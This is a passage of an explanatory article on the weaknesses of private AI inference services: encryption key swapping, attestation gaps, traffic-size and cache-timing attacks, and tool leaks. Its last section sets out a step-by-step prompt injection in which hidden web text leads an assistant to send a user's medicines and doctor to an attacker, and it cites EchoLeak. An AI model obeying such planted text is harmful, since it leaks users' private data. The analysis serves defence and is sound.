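Venice offers many AI models through one service and sells end-to-end encryption as an option. Its servers check the customer's account, count the tokens and forward the encrypted prompt to a partner, such as Phala, that runs the TEEs.

Encryption has to work in both directions. The user's software encrypts the prompt with the public key of the gateway's TEE, *g*, which it has checked through attestation. It also sends a public key of its own, *u*, so that the TEE can encrypt the answer. A request therefore has two parts:

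E(*g*, prompt), *u*

According to Miller, the format Venice uses puts *u* in a header outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrites that header on every request. NEAR AI designed this format, and Phala kept it for older software. KTibow, a security researcher, pointed out that an insider at Venice, or somebody who had broken into its servers, could replace *u* with their own key, and the TEE would then encrypt the answer for them instead of the user.

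An answer often reveals the question. If the model explains how ibuprofen affects lithium levels, it is fairly clear what the user asked. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could add an instruction for the model to repeat the whole conversation, which would expose the user's own messages as well.

The remedy is to send *u* inside the encryption:

E(*g*, prompt and *u*)

Venice's server can't open this package, and authenticated encryption would reveal any change to it. The TEE must also ignore any other key it receives. Lumo's protocol already protects the key that encrypts the answer in this way, and Confer's attested handshake produces the keys for both directions.

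Venice's attestation had proved that a genuine TEE held the private half of *g*. It did not show who could read the reply, though customers who saw the words "end-to-end encryption" would naturally assume that only they could. Bednar assumed it too, writing that Venice's infrastructure sees ciphertext, which is true only as long as Venice's server passes on the right key.

KTibow found a possible attack, but the finding doesn't show that anyone used it. Swapping a key would not change the TEE's measurement, so customers couldn't rule out earlier misuse by checking old attestations.

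### What a correct measurement can contain

Private inference services build their systems from third-party software, often written for ordinary data centres. SGLang's control routes, for example, are convenient on a closed network where only administrators can reach them, but they give attackers a way into a TEE that accepts requests from strangers. Nanos and colleagues also mention a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to connect to AI models. If a service built a similarly tampered program into its image, the attestation would still be valid.

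Startup settings can expose users' text even when the code is sound. Bednar's audit found that the Phala gateway ran a development version of dstack and that its settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could contain fragments of failed requests. Somebody could also have given an administrator remote access to the machine at startup, and the attestation wouldn't have shown it. These findings don't prove that anybody read a prompt, but each is a way for text to leave a TEE that the user's software has approved.

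The gateway also built some of its code every time it started, using stored files from earlier builds. A measurement of such a machine covers the build instructions, but not necessarily the resulting program. Confer avoids this problem by measuring its disk image.

The measurement also left out the model weights. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* shows the risk. For about 53 hours, an intruder replaced the model behind one of the company's services with a copy modified to stop it refusing requests. On one set of 100 harmful prompts, refusals fell from 98 to 1, but scores on two tests of ability stayed the same, so an ordinary customer would hardly have noticed. Prime Intellect found no evidence that prompts had leaked, so this was a failure of integrity, not confidentiality. Publishing and checking a hash of the weights, as Meta does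 for Private Processing, would have exposed the swap.

NEAR AI has released dozens of images since July, more than one a week, and a small company called teemoon has reviewed all of them. A client that automatically accepts each new image relies on someone else to have read the changes, and for most services it isn't clear that anyone has.

### Volunteers who found the open door

teemoon makes an Android app for NEAR AI, so it has a commercial interest in the service's security, but most of the others who examine these systems are volunteers. Their basic method, as Miller describes it, is to collect the attestation evidence and compare it with the published code. They look for any place where the host could change what runs, or what it can connect to, without changing the attestation. Bednar wrote a program that encrypts prompts for Venice on the user's own computer, and he then audited the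 whole route. Miller runs a dashboard that tests about twenty services every day.

This work came close to preventing the NEAR AI breach. In August, teemoon noted that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. But its reviewers missed both steps of the attack, as teemoon later wrote. They didn't realise that one of the routes could run code, and they didn't find the flaw in the proxy.

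That self-criticism is fair, but setting a password in August would have closed the control routes even if nobody had known about either step. The reviewers had given a cautious operator enough to act on. Nobody at the company is obliged to read a public file of findings, let alone answer it within a week.

The reviews of Venice went worse. Four volunteer reviews since March had covered the code with the replaceable key, and all four missed the problem. Miller did one of them and Bednar did two. The problem wasn't hidden, since Venice's own documentation, which Miller cites, describes how its server rewrites the header. The reviewers probably missed it because they were following the attestation chain, which shows what software runs on each machine, while the flaw was in the format of the messages between the machines.

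Four reviews also provide less assurance than the number suggests if the reviewers all check for the same things. If each reviewer independently had a 50% chance of missing a flaw, all four would miss it about 6% of the time. If they all shared the same idea of where to look, the chance could be close to 50%. KTibow approached the problem differently, having written a series of posts tracing which companies run the models that other services resell.

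### Which remedies would have helped

Miller says the only professional audit of this software was zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack. He knows of no private inference provider that pays outsiders to report flaws in its private service (a bug bounty). More audits and bug bounties would be obvious improvements, but they wouldn't have worked equally well in all three cases.

| Remedy | Phala | NEAR AI | Venice |
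|---|---|---|---|
| Paid audit | Likely to help, if it covered the servers in use | Likely to help | Likely to help, if it covered the message format |
| Bug bounty | Might have brought a faster response to earlier reports | Might have led someone to the flaw in the proxy | Might have brought the report sooner |
| Client that refuses unverified servers | Would help, if it checked every server on the route | No help | No help |
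| Canary prompts | Could reveal a theft | Could reveal a theft | Could reveal misuse |

Paid auditors have more time than volunteers and can see parts of a system that the company doesn't publish. Before Meta's service opened, auditors found several ways for an insider to get around its attestation. However, a company that releases an image every week would also need a smaller review of each change, and somebody has to check that the production servers use the audited settings. Phala's customers couldn't have learned from an audit of dstack that one of the company's servers was in bypass mode.

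A bounty encourages people to look for flaws between audits and gives the company a reason to reply to reports. Apple's $150,000 payment for a flaw in Private Cloud Compute shows that money can attract skilled people to this kind of system. Small providers can't match that sum, but they could promise to answer every report by a fixed deadline, which costs much less and might have been enough to get the missing password fixed.

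The remedy is stricter clients, which attestation was designed to rely on. A client should stop if any check fails, and so should each machine that checks the next one on the client's behalf. Bednar's finding about the gateway shows that the requirement for these machines is easy to neglect. Operators understandably want to record a failure and carry on, since a faulty check would otherwise interrupt the service for everyone. But a service that continues after a failed check does not give users the protection it advertised, even if it logs the failure.

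Even the strictest client would have connected to NEAR AI's server, because every check would have succeeded. The client could have refused the vulnerable version only after somebody had identified the flaw. Services can prepare for such flaws by limiting what an intruder can do. Apple's list of approved programs, for example, makes it harder for an attacker to introduce new ones. A TEE could also block all outgoing connections except the few it needs, with these rules included in the measurement. An attacker inside the TEE might still read prompts but would have more trouble sending them out.

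Canary prompts test for actual theft rather than examining a service's design, so they can catch failures that nobody thought to look for. They reveal a theft only after it happens, and only if the thief uses the bait. Dragos recommends that customers plant their own canary prompts, choose the companies behind a gateway themselves, and avoid reseller marketplaces. OpenRouter's users can restrict requests to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints, but according to the anoni.net article, merely opting out of training doesn't exclude providers that store prompts.

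Customers who have already sent secrets may have to replace them. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any confidential information in their prompts as leaked, and to revoke exposed keys and passwords. This advice is of little use to people whose prompts contained personal information that can't be revoked, such as a medical history.

Running a model at home removes the provider. Bednar estimates that two of NVIDIA's small DGX Spark computers cost about $10,000 together. Spread over two years, with electricity, that comes to $460 to $480 a month. The hosted models he has in mind cost well under $1 per million tokens, so a user would need to process more than half a billion tokens a month to save money by buying the computers.

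## What encrypted chats still reveal through traffic, shared caches and tool calls

The failures at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice were correctable mistakes, but encrypted chats also leak information when everything works as designed. An eavesdropper who can't read an answer can still measure the size and arrival time of its pieces. Other customers can time the server's replies, and a chatbot that searches the web must reveal its search terms to a search engine.

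### How message sizes follow the text

Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Users can start reading immediately, but each piece travels in its own encrypted message. The ciphers that TLS normally uses hide the content of a message without disguising its length:

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + a constant

Suppose an answer begins "Lithium levels can rise", each word is one token sent in its own message, and every message has 100 bytes of overhead. Ignoring spaces, the four messages are 107, 106, 103 and 104 bytes long. An eavesdropper subtracts 100 from each and gets the lengths of the words.

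Many different sentences can fit the same lengths. Even "She has a … and a …", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, has almost 800,000 grammatical completions. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) narrowed down the possibilities in *What Was Your Prompt?* by training two language models to turn lengths into sentences. One reconstructed the first sentence of an answer, and the other reconstructed each later sentence using the previous one as context. The training data included sample answers from the chatbot under attack, because chatbots have recognisable styles and repeat stock phrases. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and identified the topic of 55%.

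Services from OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Cloudflare were vulnerable at the time. Cloudflare responded by adding a field of random length to every streamed message, and OpenAI later began grouping varying numbers of tokens together in its API. These changes stopped the original attack, but some other attacks on traffic still worked.

### Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper may only need to know a chat's topic. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether encrypted traffic reveals that a user is asking about the legality of money laundering. They had a language model phrase the question in 100 ways and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For both sets, they recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages that came back.

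The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on 80 of the wordings and tested them on the other 20. They scored each classifier by combining how many on-topic chats it caught with how many of the chats it flagged were on-topic. Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models (the paper's summary gives 98%, but its detailed results don't support that). Message sizes alone were usually enough to identify the topic. Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%, were harder to spy on.

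These scores come from a test in which nearly half of the chats were about money laundering. The paper also estimates results for a case with 10,000 other chats for each one on the topic. The table shows what share of the flagged chats would be about money laundering, depending on how many of the on-topic chats the eavesdropper wants to catch.

| Model | Catching 5% | Catching 20% | Catching 50% |
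|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, from OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, from OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o, from Microsoft | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

All these models are old now, and several providers have changed how they stream answers, so the figures are better evidence about the method than about current services.

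### How many alarms are real

The 10.5% for GPT-4.1 mini corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,340 ordinary chats. Suppose an internet provider monitors a million chats, of which 100 are about money laundering:

- The classifier catches 50 of the 100.
- It also flags 999,900 / 2,340 ≈ 427 of the others.
- Of the 477 flagged chats, 50 are on the topic, or 10.5%.

About nine in ten of the people the classifier flags would therefore not have asked the question, even though it wrongly flags only 0.04% of ordinary chats.

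The 100% figures need some caution. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 2,340 ordinary questions, a fifth of the Quora set, and 100% means that none of them caused a false alarm. A single test of that size can't rule out an actual false-alarm rate of about one in 800. At that rate, the million chats would produce about 1,250 false alarms alongside the 50 correct ones, so fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, reports "no false alarms" but adds that the estimates are projections from limited data.

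The Quora questions also covered all sorts of subjects, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would distinguish money laundering from a similar topic such as tax evasion.

Repeated observation helps the eavesdropper. With one false alarm in 2,340 chats, a person with 100 ordinary chats has a 4% chance of being flagged once but only a 0.1% chance of being flagged twice. Two alarms are therefore much stronger evidence than one, unless the person often asks about subjects similar to the monitored topic, as a tax lawyer might. A government looking for dissidents may not need much certainty if it only wants a list of people to investigate.

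### Follow-up studies

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) later went beyond identifying a single topic and recovered on average about 70% of the information in medical and legal chats, including the users' prompts. Their attack looks up known chats with similar traffic, uses a language model to write text that would fit the observed sizes, and refines the guess by sending it to the same chatbot and comparing the traffic. The prompts followed a fixed structure, such as a list of symptoms and possible diseases, which probably made them easier to recover than ordinary conversation.

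The researchers considered the main chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google well protected because they sent tokens in large, padded groups. But many other companies build chatbots on these models, and their websites may split the text into single tokens again before sending it to the user. An attacker watching the traffic of such a GPT-based chatbot could identify which of ten topics a medical chat was about in 92% of cases, compared with 73% when watching the GPT-4o interface directly.

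For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 exchanges with ten small open-weight models. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time. It identified the type of prompt, such as summarising or writing code, 76.7% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing among the six types. For teams of AI agents, it identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy, and it could still detect the task from one agent's traffic.

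Every exchange in that study belonged to one of the categories the classifier had learned. A real eavesdropper sees many other kinds of chat, so these accuracies would fall for the same reason as in the money-laundering example.

### Padding, batching and fake messages

An operator can add random text to each message to disguise its length (padding), send several tokens together (batching), or mix in fake messages. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defenses on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was easy to attack and hard to protect.

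| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | A short wait, and text that appears in jumps |
| Fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much data |

The improvements look small but may matter a lot when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, for a version of GPT-4o mini that scored 93.4% without padding, only 1.5% of the eavesdropper's alarms were correct when a fifth of the on-topic chats were caught. This supports Microsoft's view that the attack is no longer a practical risk with padding, at least for now. McDonald and Bar Or warn that attacks may improve, and their classifiers got better with more training data.

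Batching worked better for most of the other models tested, removing most of the risk at five tokens per message. At 50 tokens per second, five tokens take a tenth of a second, a delay few users would notice. But some models that already sent four to six tokens at a time remained vulnerable, so operators need to test their own service. Sending the whole answer at once, padded to one of a few standard sizes, would hide much more. A 300-token answer would then take six seconds to appear, and its arrival time would still roughly reveal its length.

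McDonald and Bar Or notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random field called "obfuscation", and Mistral adds one called "p". Some other providers declined to act or never replied.

These are mostly ordinary services, whose operators can already read the chats. Padding matters more for a private service because the operator is one of the adversaries. Confer's operator, for example, can't read the ciphertext that its front end forwards, but could guess the topic from the sizes of the messages. A relay that hides the user's network address makes it harder to connect that topic to a person. It doesn't help against someone on the user's own Wi-Fi, who can already see which laptop is receiving the answer.

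Private services have documented less about this problem. Lumo encrypts each token of an answer separately, which reveals token lengths unless something disguises the sizes. Meta says it hides the amount of traffic between Private Processing's main program and the models that classify messages, so that staff can't infer the result. This protects a connection inside the data centre, but not the one to the user's phone. Bel-0 avoids leaking token lengths because the size of a CKKS ciphertext doesn't depend on the numbers inside it.

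### Timing another customer's prompt

A customer of the same service can use the prompt cache to try to learn what somebody else typed, without seeing their traffic. A model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer, and the server can save the result for reuse. If a later prompt starts with exactly the same text, the server skips that part of the work and starts answering sooner.

*Architecting secure prompt caching* (Verma and Servan-Schreiber, 2026) describes the danger of a shared prompt cache. If a user sends a prompt and the answer begins a few milliseconds sooner than usual, the user can conclude that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

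Bob doesn't need to guess the whole prompt at once. Suppose he knows that patients of a clinic use a standard form, and that Alice's prompt continues it with five unknown words, each from a list of 1,000. There are 10¹⁵ possible combinations. If he can test the first word, then the second and so on, he needs at most 5,000 attempts. (Many caches store text in blocks of several tokens, so in practice he may have to guess a few words at a time.)

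Random delays are a poor defence. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) shows that the 20-millisecond delays used in an earlier defence leave the attacker with an advantage of 0.994, where 0 is guessing and 1 is certainty. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per answer, depending on how much time the cache saved. The tests used an idle server, where timing is easiest to measure. The figures are for an attacker who averages many measurements, and the delays have to be more than twice as long against one who compares the earliest answers.

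Carefully chosen delays add less latency. *Isonomy* (2026) compares rules for delaying the first token so that a cached prompt looks like an uncached one. Using the same target time for every request added 1.95 seconds on average. Adjusting the target to server load reduced this to 0.83 seconds, and predicting how long each request would have taken without the cache reduced it to 0.17 seconds.

The delay also has to cover the rest of the answer. If the server holds back only the first token, the next few may already have been generated and arrive in a burst, which reveals that the model started early. *Mirage* (2026) therefore delays the whole stream.

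### Separate caches, and who controls the key

Operators can avoid these delays by not sharing caches between customers. They usually do this with a cache salt, a secret value that the server treats as the first word of each customer's prompts. Alice's and Bob's prompts then differ from the start, so Bob can never match anything that Alice sent. According to Verma and Servan-Schreiber, OpenAI and Anthropic separate their caches by organisation or workspace. Colleagues who share a cache could still test guesses about each other's prompts, which might matter in a law firm that keeps some cases confidential even internally.

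Who chooses the salt also matters for a private service. Tinfoil, where Verma and Servan-Schreiber work, runs models in TEEs. If it derived the salt from a customer's account key, which it needs for billing, it could send guessed prompts under that customer's name and time the answers to find matches. Tinfoil's app therefore generates a second secret on the user's device and encrypts it so that only the TEE can read it. The TEE combines this secret with the customer's identity to choose the cache. Because Tinfoil doesn't know the secret, it can't test guesses against that customer's cache.

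Customers who use other software and don't supply a secret get a cache based on their account key alone. This keeps out other customers but not Tinfoil.

When caches are separated by customer, the server has to process common text, such as a popular set of instructions, again for each customer. That seems acceptable for a private service, since nobody has to wait for an artificial delay. Tinfoil keeps the caches only in the GPU's memory, where they disappear at a restart, but sets no other time limit. Meta's Private Processing keeps no such cache between requests, so a new request has nothing to match, but the service has to process the earlier turns of a chat again every time.

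### When the model has to ask someone else

Assistants increasingly use other programs, called tools, to search the web, read email or make bookings. Forough and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that protecting the model doesn't automatically protect the rest of this system. A TEE may contain the model, its memory and the user's passwords, but the search engine or booking service usually runs outside it. The researchers found no established framework that secures the whole system.

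To answer the question about ibuprofen and lithium, the model could search for "ibuprofen lithium interaction", which reveals little about the user. If the user had also mentioned a doctor at a small clinic and the model included the doctor and clinic in the search, the search provider might be able to identify the patient.

WhatsApp's Private Processing sends search queries through Meta's ordinary servers. Tinfoil's *How We Implemented Private AI Web Search* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which the TEE opens its own encrypted connection to the search company Exa. Tinfoil can't read the query, and Exa sees one shared account for all of Tinfoil's users.

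| | Private Processing | Tinfoil |
|---|---|---|
| User's control | A setting turns search on or off | Search is off until the user turns it on |
| Who can read a query | Meta and the search provider | Exa |
| Restrictions | Five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters | A filter blocks queries with personal details |
| Disclosure | The app shows the exact queries | The app says when it has blocked a query |

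Tinfoil tested its system on 8,976 messages from customer support conversations. The model searched the web for 22% of them, and the filter flagged 55 of the 1,955 queries, or about 3%. A review by another AI model found that four of those flags were wrong and that the filter had missed two real cases. In a separate test on text known to contain personal details, the filter caught 95%.

Most of the flagged queries contained details like passport and bank account numbers. A filter that looks for such details may miss sensitive information in ordinary words, such as a mention of a small clinic together with a rare illness. Customer support conversations are also an easier test than conversations in which people ask a chatbot about their health.

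Tinfoil discloses two other limits. Exa's promise not to store queries is contractual, and users can't verify it. If a court forced both companies to cooperate, they could also compare the times of users' messages with the times of searches. Tinfoil says this could work because it has so few users. If only one person sent a message in the second before a query reached Exa, that person's message probably triggered the query.

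### Pages that give the model orders

A search also brings text from strangers into the TEE. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, note that language models can't reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted input. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection:

1. The attacker publishes a page about drug interactions with hidden text that tells AI assistants to look up further information.
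2. The assistant finds the page while answering the question about lithium.
3. The hidden text tells it to open another address on the attacker's site and to include the user's medicines and doctor in that address.
4. The assistant obeys, and the attacker's server records the address.

The TEE protects its memory throughout, and the attestation is valid, because the measured software is doing what it was built to do. In 2025, the EchoLeak attack showed that this can happen in a commercial product. According to Forough and colleagues, a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

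How much an attacker can gain depends on where the tool sends its requests. If the assistant can only submit search terms, the stolen details go to the search provider, and the attacker still needs a way to retrieve them. If the assistant can open any web address or send email, it can send the details directly to the attacker. An assistant that reads a user's inbox is especially exposed, because anyone can put text into the inbox by sending a message.

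Meta limits the number and length of queries partly for this reason. Tinfoil doesn't consider prompt injection a significant risk for its search because Exa returns reputable sources. That is too optimistic, since reputable sites also publish comments and other text from users. Sending queries only to Exa still reduces the risk.

Asking the user to approve every query would prevent some leaks. Tinfoil decided against it because one question may need several searches, and people who see many requests soon approve them without reading. A service could instead make the model write all its queries before it reads any results. A malicious page could then distort the answer but couldn't influence what the model searches for. However, the model couldn't follow up on what it found, which is often why people use an agent.

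Abdollahi and colleagues propose putting the agent, the model and each outside app into separate TEEs on the user's own device, with checked connections between them. No commercial hardware supports the design yet, so they tested it on a prototype board, where it added less than 5.15% to the running time. The design stops a malicious app from reading the agent's memory, but the app still receives whatever the agent sends it.
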